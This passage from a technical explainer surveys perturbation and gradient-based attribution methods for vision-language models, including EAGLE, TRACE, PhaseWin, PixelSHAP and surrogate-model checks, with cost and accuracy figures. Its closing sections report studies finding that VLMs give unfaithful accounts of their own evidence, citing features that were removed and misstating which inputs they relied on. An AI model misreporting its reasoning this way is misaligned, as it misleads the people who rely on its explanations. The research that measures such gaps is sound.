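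An exact calculation for 64 regions would need 2⁶⁴ subsets, about 18 quintillion. An alternative is to reveal the regions one by one in random orders and average the change in score when each region appears. The blank and full photos need one pass each, and each order adds 63, so 50 orders take 3,152 passes. KernelSHAP uses a regression like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives this result, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how sampling subsets turns it into an approximation. The results also depend on what replaces the hidden regions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by that choice and by how they estimate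 the values.

### Greedy search with EAGLE

Search methods look directly for a few regions that together restore the answer. An average over all subsets doesn't identify such a combination, because both halves of the mug can score high even if showing the second adds nothing to the first.

EAGLE, the method by Chen and colleagues whose influence score helps to select answer tokens, rates a set of regions S by

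F(S) = Σₜ p(yₜ | S) + Σₜ [1 − p(yₜ | V∖S)]

where V∖S means all the regions except S, and each probability also depends on the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The first sum is high if the regions in S are sufficient for the answer. The second is high if they are necessary, so that the answer becomes unlikely without them. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest F.

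In this invented example, the photo has only three regions.

| Visible regions | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Mug | 0.80 |
| Red coaster | 0.40 |
| Blue notebook | 0.05 |
| Mug and coaster | 0.90 |
| Mug and notebook | 0.80 |
| Coaster and notebook | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The mug alone has F = 0.80 + (1 − 0.35) = 1.45, compared with 0.60 for the coaster and 0.15 for the notebook, so the mug comes first. Adding the coaster raises F to 0.90 + (1 − 0.05) = 1.85, while adding the notebook would lower it to 1.40. The coaster therefore comes second and the notebook last, leaving F at 1.85.

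EAGLE draws a map by giving the top region a score of 0 and each later region the previous region's score minus the change in F when the new region is added. The coaster gets −0.40. Adding the notebook doesn't change F, so it also gets −0.40 and has the same colour as the coaster. The order in which regions are added is more informative than the colours, and a plot of F at each step shows where the useful regions end.

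For 64 regions, the search scores 2,080 sets. Each set needs one pass for S and one for the rest of the photo, for a total of 4,160 passes.

| Model | Task | LLaVA-CAM: insertion | Adapted iGOS++: insertion | EAGLE: insertion | EAGLE: memory and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Captions | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.597 | 16 GB, 258 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Questions | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 15 GB, 253 s |
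| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Captions | 0.561 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 18 GB, 436 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Questions | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.782 | 17 GB, 221 s |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | Captions | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.767 | 12 GB, 804 s |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | Questions | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.801 | 12 GB, 177 s |

EAGLE has the best insertion score in every row, though it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, LLaVA-CAM needs 37 gigabytes and 15 seconds. EAGLE needs less than half the memory but takes 17 times as long.

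The gap is wider for words that depend on the image. Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison on only the tokens whose values changed by more than 0.2 when they masked the whole image. On those tokens, EAGLE's insertion score for LLaVA-1.5 captions was 0.534, against 0.412 for LLaVA-CAM.

For single object words, TAM is a much faster alternative to EAGLE if the user can read the model's internal vectors. On Qwen2.5-VL, TAM reached an insertion score of 0.577 in 5 seconds, while EAGLE reached 0.811 in 436 seconds. On LLaVA-1.5, TAM scored 0.386, below both gradient methods, and its highest point fell inside the named object's box in 18 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for EAGLE.

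Dropping the necessity term halves the number of passes the search needs. For Qwen2.5-VL captions, this hardly changed the insertion score (0.698 instead of 0.701), but it worsened the deletion score from 0.460 to 0.525. Using 36 regions instead of 64 reduces the number of passes to less than a third, and the insertion score fell only to 0.687.

### When greedy choices go wrong

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for scores with diminishing returns, known as submodular scores: if adding regions never lowers the score, the chosen set reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score for its size. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that this guarantee doesn't cover scores like EAGLE's. For a single answer token, adding region e to an empty set changes F by

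p(e) − p(none) + p(all) − p(all except e)

Adding e last, after every other region, changes F by the same amount as adding it first. Under diminishing returns, the gain from adding e can only shrink or stay the same as the set grows, so equal first and last gains would mean that the gain is constant and regions never interact. In the example, the mug adds 1.30 if it comes first, 1.25 if it comes second and 1.30 if it comes last, so F does not have diminishing returns. Greedy search can still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

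PhaseWin saves passes by scoring all remaining regions only at the start of each phase. It accepts the best region, puts those with nearly as large a gain into a pool, drops those with a tiny gain, and leaves the rest for the next phase. Within the pool, it rescores only a few leading candidates at a time, and it starts a new phase when their gains become small.

The table gives results for captions by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The target was the average probability of selected caption tokens.

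| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.532 | – |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.525 | 0.546 | – |
| iGOS++ | 0.538 | 0.530 | – |
| RISE | 0.561 | 0.509 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.641 | 0.437 | 4,169 |
| PhaseWin | 0.635 | 0.452 | 1,413 |

On these tests, PhaseWin keeps nearly all of greedy search's advantage with a third as many passes. RISE, which masks at random, uses the most passes but improves only slightly on the gradient methods.

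### TRACE: searching for one small mask

Many users want a small set of regions that is enough for the answer, not a ranking of all 64. The best set of ten may not be the first ten that a greedy search picks, and there are about 151 billion ways to choose 10 regions from 64. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search these sets with TRACE in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. TRACE uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates, keeps the best and makes the next draw resemble them.

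TRACE gives each region a number θ, initially 0, and draws 32 masks of exactly ten regions. Regions with a higher θ are more likely to enter a mask. The model scores each mask by the answer's probability with only those ten regions visible, so a mask costs one pass. TRACE keeps the best seven masks and computes the share p̂ of them that contain each region. It then updates

p̃ = 0.95 · p̂ + 0.05 · (10/64)

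θ ← 0.3 · θ + 0.7 · log[p̃ / (1 − p̃)]

The small constant in the first line stops any region from dropping out for good. θ rises from 0 to 1.07 for a region in six of the seven masks and falls from 0 to −3.39 for a region in none of them. The first draw of the next round is then about 87 times as likely to pick the first region as the second. After five rounds and about 165 passes in total, TRACE returns the best mask found.

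Gu and colleagues use two assumptions to estimate the benefit of adapting the draws. The first is that half a per cent of all masks are nearly as good as the best one, which would give 160 purely random draws a 55 per cent chance of including such a mask. The second is that each round multiplies the odds of drawing one by 1.5, which would raise the chance to 88 per cent.

The main test uses RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. Chen and colleagues had used it to look for the causes of wrong answers. They found that a surfboard led LLaVA-1.5 to report a snowboard, and that InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork but recognised it once they removed the fork's head. The TRACE experiments take questions the model got wrong and search for regions that make the correct answer likely. A case counts as repaired if the model answers correctly from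 those regions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion: repaired | Passes | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion: repaired | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 69.6% | – | 68.3% | – |
| iGOS++ | 72.6% | – | 70.3% | – |
| TRACE, one mask | 94.4% | 165 | 96.0% | 164 |
| PhaseWin | 99.6% | 2,061 | 99.0% | 1,708 |
| Greedy search | 99.3% | 4,092 | 99.3% | 4,241 |

TRACE gets a single attempt, while each of the other methods succeeds if any step along its ranking gives the right answer. This makes TRACE's lead over the gradient methods more impressive, but it also means that the full searches, which repair over 99 per cent, were scored by an easier standard than TRACE.

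These figures don't show that TRACE can correct a model in use, because its search requires the right answer. The test may also be easy to pass. If the model wrongly reports a snowboard, the right answer is "no", and hiding five sixths of the photo may produce a "no" whichever regions remain. The best of 160 random masks and a blank image would both be useful comparisons.

A TRACE mask is also only one of many possible explanations. On 100 images with a CLIP classifier, Gu and colleagues found that only 46 per cent of the top eight regions in a ten-region mask also appeared in the eight-region mask. Chance alone would give about 12 per cent, but the model may still have used a region that one mask leaves out. Running the search with several random seeds shows which regions recur.

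TRACE can also supply the first regions for a greedy search. On the original POPE questions with Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the insertion score only from 0.931 to 0.935 and reduced the number of passes only from 4,148 to 3,984. TRACE's main advantage is that it can stop after 165 passes.

### How much memory the gradient methods really need

The TRACE experiments suggest that the large apparent memory advantage of forward-only methods is mostly due to software. Gu and colleagues measured the gradient methods' memory use twice, once in their original form and once with memory-saving settings. TRACE has only one memory figure because it needs no backward pass.

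| Model and method | Original memory | With memory-saving settings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-CAM | 27.1 GB | 16.0 GB | 11.3 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, iGOS++ | 35.2 GB | 18.4 GB | 22.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TRACE | 7.2 GB | – | 15.8 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-CAM | 37.1 GB | 16.3 GB | 15.4 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, iGOS++ | 93.9 GB | 18.9 GB | 22.5 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, TRACE | 13.4 GB | – | 22.3 s |

For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers froze the weights, turned on checkpointing and used fused attention where available. They also turned off key-value caching, processed one copy at a time and limited photos to 336 pixels a side. These changes cut the memory gap between iGOS++ and TRACE from 80.5 gigabytes to 5.5, so about 93 per cent of the original gap came from the implementation. The model's weights account for almost all of TRACE's 13.4 gigabytes.

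The figures for Qwen2.5-VL are harder to interpret. That model produces more visual tokens for larger photos, and the memory-saving settings capped photos at 448 pixels a side. Some of the saving may therefore come from smaller inputs.

EAGLE's memory advantage over iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 would probably shrink in the same way. Someone with the weights and a 24 GB GPU can run either kind of method, so the choice depends on quality and running time.

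### Counting requests

When a model is accessed through an API, the provider handles memory, and the user's concerns are the number of requests and the time they take. That time depends on how many requests can be sent at once. RISE's masks are independent, so their requests can be sent in parallel, but a greedy search can't start its second step until it has the results of the first.

| Method, for 64 regions | Requests | Batches that must wait for earlier results |
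|---|---|---|
| Covering one region at a time | 65 | 1 |
| TRACE | About 165 | 5, plus a few single requests |
| PhaseWin | About 1,400 to 2,200 | Varies with the photo |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | 3,152 | 1 |
| EAGLE's greedy search | 4,160 | 64 |
| RISE with the usual settings | 5,000 | 1 |

Noise in the returned scores affects a search for the best mask more than an average over many masks. Suppose identical requests give probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.02. If 160 masks were equally good, the best-scoring one would appear about 0.05 better than it is, because the search picks the score with the most favorable noise. Averaging a few new scores for that mask gives a fair estimate.

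### Estimating a gradient from scores

Scores can also approximate the gradient itself. The direct way is to change one input number by a small step ε and compute

[f(x + ε) − f(x)] / ε

Changing each of the 338,688 values in LLaVA-1.5's input separately takes 338,689 queries, including one for the unchanged photo. Brightening one whole patch at a time takes 577 queries and gives the slope of the score with respect to each patch's brightness.

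Perturbing single pixels fails because it takes too many queries and also because the effects are so small. Most interfaces accept ordinary image files, in which the smallest possible change is one colour level out of 255. With a derivative of 0.020, as in the earlier finite-difference check, that step changes the log-probability of "red" by about 0.0003. Resizing, compression or randomness at the provider's end can easily hide such a small change. Brightening a patch changes 588 values at once, so its effect is more likely to be detectable, unless the individual effects cancel.

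Another approach changes all the inputs at once in random directions. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂. A step of (1, 1) raises f by 4, and multiplying the step by this change gives (4, 4). A step of (1, −1) raises f by 2 and gives (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), which is the gradient. With noise ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, the general estimate is

gradient ≈ average of f(x + ε) · ε / σ²

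This estimates the gradient averaged over noisy copies, so it approximates SmoothGrad without a backward pass. Pairing each ε with −ε reduces the error because the constant part of f cancels.

Estimates from random directions still get less accurate as the number of inputs grows. For a linear score that depends equally on d inputs, the typical error after n directions is √(d/n) times the true slope. With 5,000 directions, the error is about eight times the slope for 338,688 pixel values, but only a third of it for 576 patches. Testing each patch in turn would take just 577 queries, so random directions help mainly when a single patch has too small an effect to measure.

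GEEX, the method by Cai and Wunder, combines this estimate with integrated gradients. Each query picks a random point α on the line from the baseline x′ to the photo and adds random noise:

GEEXᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of f(x′ + α(x − x′) + ε) · εᵢ / σ²

With enough queries, GEEX satisfies completeness, as integrated gradients does. For larger photos, GEEX blurs the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. This lowers the variance of each pixel's gradient estimate but makes the estimate biased.

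Cai and Wunder tested it on image classifiers, using 5,000 queries per image. The scores below come from a deletion test in which higher is better. The test replaced deleted pixels with those of a baseline, which was black for MNIST's handwritten digits and a blurred copy of each photo for ImageNet.

| Method | Needs gradients | MNIST, 784 values per image | ImageNet, 268,203 values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
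| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | 0.884 | 0.378 |
| GEEX | No | 0.947 | 0.795 |
| RISE | No | 0.910 | 0.766 |
| LIME | No | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Random order | No | 0.309 | 0.400 |

On small images, GEEX matched integrated gradients. On photos it did worse, as the error formula would suggest, but it still beat RISE and LIME, and more queries narrowed the gap with integrated gradients. When the researchers replaced deleted pixels with random noise instead, the ImageNet scores were closer, at 0.906 against 0.916, and LIME overtook RISE. None of these tests involved a VLM.

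A successor, *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025), may suit VLMs better. It estimates gradients in a substitute space instead of pixel space, so it can handle any type of input. Cai, Ardoin and Wunder show that its results are unbiased estimates of Shapley values. When the inputs are regions of a photo, it is therefore more an alternative to KernelSHAP than to a pixel gradient.

### What "black-box" assumes

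Chen and colleagues call EAGLE a black-box method, and Gu and colleagues say the same of TRACE, meaning that neither method needs gradients or internal values. But both teams worked with open-weight models, which let them compute the probability of any answer token under any mask. EAGLE's formula requires teacher forcing, which many commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities don't offer.

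Hiding the mug may change the model's response from "The mug is red" to "There is no mug". If the interface scores only what the model generates, the log-probabilities are then for a different sentence, which has no position where "red" would have come next. Averaging them would measure the model's confidence in whatever it says, so a region could look unimportant because hiding it produced a different but equally confident answer.

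A list of alternatives at each position recovers some of this. Suppose the model answers in one word, and with the mug hidden the top five are "black" (0.50), "grey" (0.20), "brown" (0.10), "white" (0.08) and "blue" (0.05). "Red" isn't on the list, so its probability is at most 0.05. Setting it to 0.025 gives an error of at most 0.025 on the probability scale. On the logarithmic scale the error has no limit, because the true value could be −3.1 or −15. Converting the scores to probabilities before combining them is therefore safer when the lists are truncated.

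A token missing from a list of the k most likely tokens has a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), since each of the k listed tokens is at least as likely. This limit is about 17 per cent for a list of five and 5 per cent for a list of twenty.

Truncation does the most harm at the start of a search. EAGLE's first step shows one region out of 64 at a time, and "red" may be missing from the list for nearly all of them, so the search has no basis for choosing between regions. TRACE can have the same problem because its first masks show only ten regions. It helps to try a few dozen random masks first and to show enough of the photo that "red" usually stays on the list. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP can use such masks directly, and TRACE can use a larger mask size.

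### Asking for a one-token answer

The most reliable workaround is to change the question so that the answer is a single token and the alternatives are known in advance. For RePOPE, Chen and colleagues told the models to begin their answers with "Yes" or "No" and explained only that first token. When a model wrongly answered "Yes", they computed the attribution for "No". Both words will usually be among the five most likely tokens, even when the photo is heavily masked.

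For the mug, one can ask "Is the mug red? Answer Yes or No" and use

score = log p("Yes") − log p("No")

If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.02 for the full photo, the score is 3.88. If hiding the mug changes them to 0.10 and 0.85, the score falls to −2.14. Probability assigned to other words doesn't distort the score. If the list also includes variants such as lower-case "yes", their probabilities should be added to the main form's before taking logarithms.

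Asking "Is the mug red?" instead of asking for its colour suggests an answer, so a map of the model's agreement may differ from a map of how it would name the colour unprompted. With the mug hidden, "No" could mean that the mug is another colour or that no mug is visible. A multiple-choice question with the options red, orange, blue, black and "can't tell" separates these cases and can still be answered with one letter. Models may prefer certain letters, so it's worth repeating the test with the options in a different order, which doubles the number of requests.

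Attribution can cover longer answers if the interface lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. If the user writes "The mug is", the list of log-probabilities for the next token should contain "red". Each token of the answer then needs its own request for every altered photo, so explaining a 12-token sentence with TRACE would take about 2,000 requests instead of 165. It is usually better to explain only the word that matters.

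## Attribution when only the answer text is returned

A user who sees only the answer text has to turn answers into numbers before running any of the perturbation methods. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls a function that does this a scalarizer.

### Scoring an answer

Exact match gives 1 if the new answer equals the original and 0 otherwise. It suits one-word answers, once the user normalizes capitalization and punctuation, but it misses drops in the model's support for an answer that don't change the answer. On 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes", *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that every alteration of the image lowered the model's average support for "yes", and warned that counting correct decisions can understate the loss of visual evidence.

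Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so they are usually scored by similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors. Answers that contradict each other can score higher than answers that agree. "The mug on the desk is red" and "The mug on the desk is blue" share all but one word, so they may score higher than "The mug on the desk is red" and "Red". A language model can rate similarity instead. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) used such ratings to compare descriptions of 200 images before and after a black window covered about a third of each image.

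A third option is to test whether the new text logically implies the original answer. The choice between these scores can reverse a result, as it did in an experiment on text models. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 which sentences of a prompt had led to a sentence it wrote. They scored how well the model's output preserved that sentence when the prompt contained only the chosen sentences, and subtracted the score when the prompt left them out. The difference was 0.066 when scored by implication and −0.099 by cosine similarity.

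The frequency of an answer over repeated samples is the closest substitute for its probability. If the model outputs "red" in 18 of 20 samples, the score is 0.90. When the model reasons before answering, each sample includes new reasoning, so the frequency also captures the photo's effect on that reasoning, which teacher forcing leaves out.

### What sampling costs

With n answers per condition, the standard error of the difference between two frequencies p₁ and p₂ is

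√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For proportions of 0.9 and 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of answers per condition. With 100 answers per condition it is 0.05, so the drop of 0.1 equals two standard errors. An occlusion map with 64 regions then takes 65 × 100 = 6,500 calls, including 100 for the intact photo.

Even this standard is modest, because a real drop of 0.1 would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 answers per condition. Among 64 regions with no effect, about three would by chance show a change of more than two standard errors, in either direction.

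Larger effects are much cheaper to detect. The table starts from a frequency of 0.9 for the intact photo and uses the two-standard-error rule.

| Frequency with the region hidden | Answers per condition | Calls for 64 regions | Calls for 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 6,500 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 1,950 | 270 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 975 | 135 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 390 | 54 |

The formula is rough for small samples, so ten answers are a sensible minimum. Object-sized regions save calls because there are fewer of them and because hiding the whole mug usually has a larger effect than hiding a corner of it. A user can also collect five answers per object, pick the two objects with the largest drops and test those with 30 new answers each. The answers from the first round shouldn't count in the second, because the selection favours objects whose drops were large by chance.

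Sampling doesn't help if the model returns "red" every time for the intact photo and for every copy with one region hidden. The user then has to hide several regions at once, or show one region alone.

*AnswerMap* (2026) divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself and asks a yes-or-no question about whether the object is there. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. If the mug's row scores 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. Scoring all 64 cells takes 16 queries. The published version gets the probabilities from first-token log-probabilities, including those of GPT-6 Sol. When only the answer text is returned, the share of "yes" in ten repeated answers per strip could replace them, for a total of 160 calls.

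When two objects match the question, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross. Another limitation is that the method locates the mug, which may not be what made the model answer "red".

### PixelSHAP

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) describes PixelSHAP, a method that assigns scores to whole objects. A detector, GroundingDINO, draws boxes around the objects, and a segmentation model, SAM, traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides different sets of objects, and the VLM answers the same question about each altered photo. Each set's score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. For GPT-4o, the embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

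An object's attribution is its Shapley value, computed from these similarities. For ten objects, the exact calculation needs 1,024 versions of the photo. PixelSHAP first hides each object by itself and then hides a few random combinations, so it needs only slightly more queries than there are objects. Goldshmidt reports that single removals alone give a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for text prompts. Single removals would fail on a photo with two red mugs where either one is enough for the answer.

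Covering an object exactly to its outline leaves a silhouette, so a covered mug still looks like a mug. Covering the whole bounding box removes the silhouette but may also hide part of a neighboring object, such as a notebook next to the mug. Goldshmidt's compromise, bounding box with overlap avoidance (BBOA), covers the box but leaves any other detected object inside it visible.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o photos of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with boxes around the objects. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photo and named the object needed to answer it. The table shows how often PixelSHAP ranked that object first.

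| Model | BBOA | Exact outline | Whole box | Time per photo with BBOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 57.6% | 53.2% | 53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 28 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 49.8% | 49.3% | 43.9% | 17 s |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 52.7% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 74 s |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre succeeds in 37.5 per cent of cases. PixelSHAP improves on this by 23 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini, but by only 12 and 15 points for the two open-weight models. Goldshmidt reports the gain as 23 to 30 points across models, which leaves out the open-weight results.

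These figures measure plausibility. GPT-4o picked each target by judging what the question required, without hiding any objects, so a model that relied on a different object would lower the score even if PixelSHAP had explained it correctly. A second measure, the fall in similarity after hiding the top-ranked object, is closer to measuring faithfulness but depends on how much of the photo is hidden. Hiding whole boxes produced the largest falls on all four models. Hiding the largest object lowered similarity by 23.7 points, compared with 21.4 for the object that PixelSHAP ranked first on LLaVA-1.5 with BBOA.

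PixelSHAP assigns no attribution to anything the detector misses, including most of the background, because those parts stay visible in every copy. Its scores can also reflect rewording that would have occurred with nothing hidden. If repeated answers about the intact photo typically have a similarity of 0.93 to one another, a similarity of 0.92 with the notebook hidden is not evidence that the notebook affected the answer.

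### Hide and Seek: concepts across many photos

PixelSHAP explains one answer about one photo, but testing whether neckties make a model write "he" in captions takes many photos. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates finding them. The user supplies a concept, such as "tie", and a collection of images. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, selects the 50 images that best fit the concept. In each image, the method marks the patches that match the concept more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, about 7 per cent of the image. It then tries seven ways of hiding these patches, including blur, black, white and noise, and keeps the one that removes the most of the concept, as measured by SigLIP.

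The model under study processes each image with and without the concept. The concept's score is the average change in output divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With 50 images, a score of 0.28 is two standard errors from zero.

Tokas and colleagues applied this to ten captioning models, including GPT-4o and LLaVA, with 79 kinds of object as concepts. Their output score was the total probability of male words in the caption minus that of female words. Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning concepts for nine of the ten models, toasters for eight and backpacks for seven. Cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning for seven, and hair dryers for six. A count of six is weak evidence, because one or two of the 79 concepts would still appear on six or more lists if each model's list were random.

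With text alone, a user can replace the probabilities with +1 for a caption that contains male words and −1 for one that contains female words. One caption per version, or 100 calls per concept, may be enough because averaging over 50 images already reduces the sampling noise.

On image classifiers, Hide and Seek's scores agreed better with reference values than those of TCAV, a method that needs the model's internals. For one network trained on photos of faces, the rank correlation was 0.62 for Hide and Seek and 0.32 for TCAV. For the same kind of network trained on everyday scenes, Hide and Seek reached only 0.32, but the best alternative reached 0.17. The reference values came from hiding concepts and measuring the change in output, which favours Hide and Seek because it does the same. Hide and Seek can't handle concepts without a location, such as lighting, and hiding a tie also hides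 some of the shirt around it.

### Borrowing gradients from a stand-in model

To explain a closed model's answer with gradients, the user gives an open-weight stand-in the same photo and question, supplies the closed model's answer by teacher forcing, and computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The stand-in should assign that answer a high probability, and blurring the photo should lower it. Otherwise, the attribution map explains an answer that the stand-in wouldn't produce or would produce without using the photo.

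This assumes that both models rely on the same evidence. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this directly in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), but only on text. They asked eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes-or-no questions about short passages. They then removed one sentence at a time from each passage and recorded how the log-odds of the answer changed. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds changes explained by a straight-line fit to another's.

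| What the researchers compared | Pairs of models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All | 0.718 |
| Log-odds of the answer | Open with closed | 0.669 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | All | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | Open with closed | 0.404 |
| Effects of removing a word | All | 0.168 |
| Average attention | Open only | 0.904 |

Models that give the same answer therefore often differ in which parts of the text affect it, especially at the level of single words. Noise accounts for only a small part of this difference, since repeated measurements of the sentence effects gave an r² of at least 0.913. Similar attention would not show that two models depend on the same text, because one model's average attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in the removal effects.

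The stand-in does better when the evidence is concentrated in one segment. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters to explain GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 29 per cent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 per cent of the time. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47 per cent of the time. Its confidence in the answer did not help predict which prompts it would explain well.

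For images, the evidence is indirect. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how strongly changes to the image affected VLMs' answers to each question. The average rank correlation was 0.51 between models of the same family and 0.37 between models of different families. Even if two models rely on the image for the same questions, they could use different parts of it. The vision encoder made the bigger difference to the masks of Xing and colleagues, but vendors of closed models seldom disclose it, so a user can't choose a stand-in to match. Comparing maps from two stand-ins of different families at least shows where the maps differ.

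### Checking the borrowed map on the closed model

A map from a stand-in is a guess until the closed model confirms it. One design takes 60 calls:

1. Ask the closed model about the intact photo 20 times.
2. Cover the regions that the stand-in ranks highest, up to about an eighth of the photo, and ask 20 times.
3. Make 20 copies with a random region of the same total size and similar shape covered, and ask once about each.

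If "red" appears 19 times, 6 times and 18 times, the stand-in has found something the closed model depends on. As an example of a good result, *AnswerMap* reports that covering the highest-scoring eighth of its maps changed 53.4 per cent of the correct answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had given about text in photos. Covering random regions of the same size changed 8.2 per cent, and covering regions chosen by attention changed 18.8 per cent.

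Random regions are an easy control to beat, because most of them fall on the desk or the wall. Covering the blue notebook is a harder control. A third is to cover the region a person would pick without seeing a map. If that works as well as covering the region picked from the stand-in's gradient, the gradient has added nothing.

A failed check is less conclusive. If the photo contains a second red mug, covering the first may not change the answer even though the closed model used both. Showing the closed model only the highlighted region can help distinguish this case from a bad map.

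### Training a model to imitate the dependence

Rezaee and colleagues train a model for the purpose instead of borrowing one. Their method, ESCI, covers text only. It collects prompts and responses from the target and trains a network to give each pair an "energy", which should be low if the sentences of the prompt and response belong together and high if they come from different pairs. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. After training, ESCI needs no further calls to the target.

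Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls. Rezaee and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 calls per prompt, so LIME reaches that total after 20 prompts. Removing each sentence once is simpler and takes 16 calls for their prompts, which have about 15 sentences. That method would reach 20,000 calls only after 1,250 prompts.

The table shows the scores by logical implication, on a task in which the models wrote biographies from lists of facts. Higher is better.

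| How the prompt sentences were chosen | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME with text output only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |

ESCI outperforms Llama's own explanations but not Gemma's, although Rezaee and colleagues write that it outperforms both. ESCI also learns which sentences tend to go together, but that doesn't mean one caused the other. A version for images would have to learn such associations for regions of photos and need new training for each closed model.

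### Asking the model to point

Asking the model for its evidence takes the least compute. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) gives a prompt that does this, written for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The prompt asks for a one-sentence answer and a labelled box around every object or region the answer is based on, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. If the image doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so and return an empty list.

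The boxes are the model's own account of its answer, and may not show what led to it. A model asked the colour of a mug can draw a box around the mug because the question mentions it, even if something else led it to answer "red". A poor box also doesn't prove that the model relied on poor evidence. *AnswerMap* describes a medical model, Lingshu-7B, that returned unusable coordinates for 30 per cent of descriptions. The model's points fell on the right object 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for the average position in a map built from its yes-or-no probabilities.

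In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) test whether a VLM's explanations are faithful by editing the image. They ask the model for an answer and an explanation, extract the visual features that the explanation cites, and use an image generator to change them one at a time. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the image generator replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

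An edit can pass even if the answer stays the same. A model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still say "car" once the headlights are gone, as long as it no longer cites them. A language model therefore judged both the answer and the explanation. Across 300 image–question pairs, the share of edits that passed both checks ranged from 0.44 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

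Some of the failures may have other causes. A model that still reports strings may have misperceived the edited image, and that mistake is little evidence of why it gave its first answer. The check on the edits also accepted images in which up to 30 per cent of the area outside the target had changed. With GPT-5.2 as extractor and judge, Gemini's score fell to 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the image editor.

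A whole input is easier to remove cleanly than part of one. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to classify films by genre from a poster and a plot summary. When given both inputs, the models produced reports implying that only the text was sufficient for their answer in 48.8 per cent of cases. Removing each input in turn showed that this was true in 25.5 per cent. The answer needed both inputs in 38 per cent of cases, but the models' reports implied this in only 14.3 per cent.

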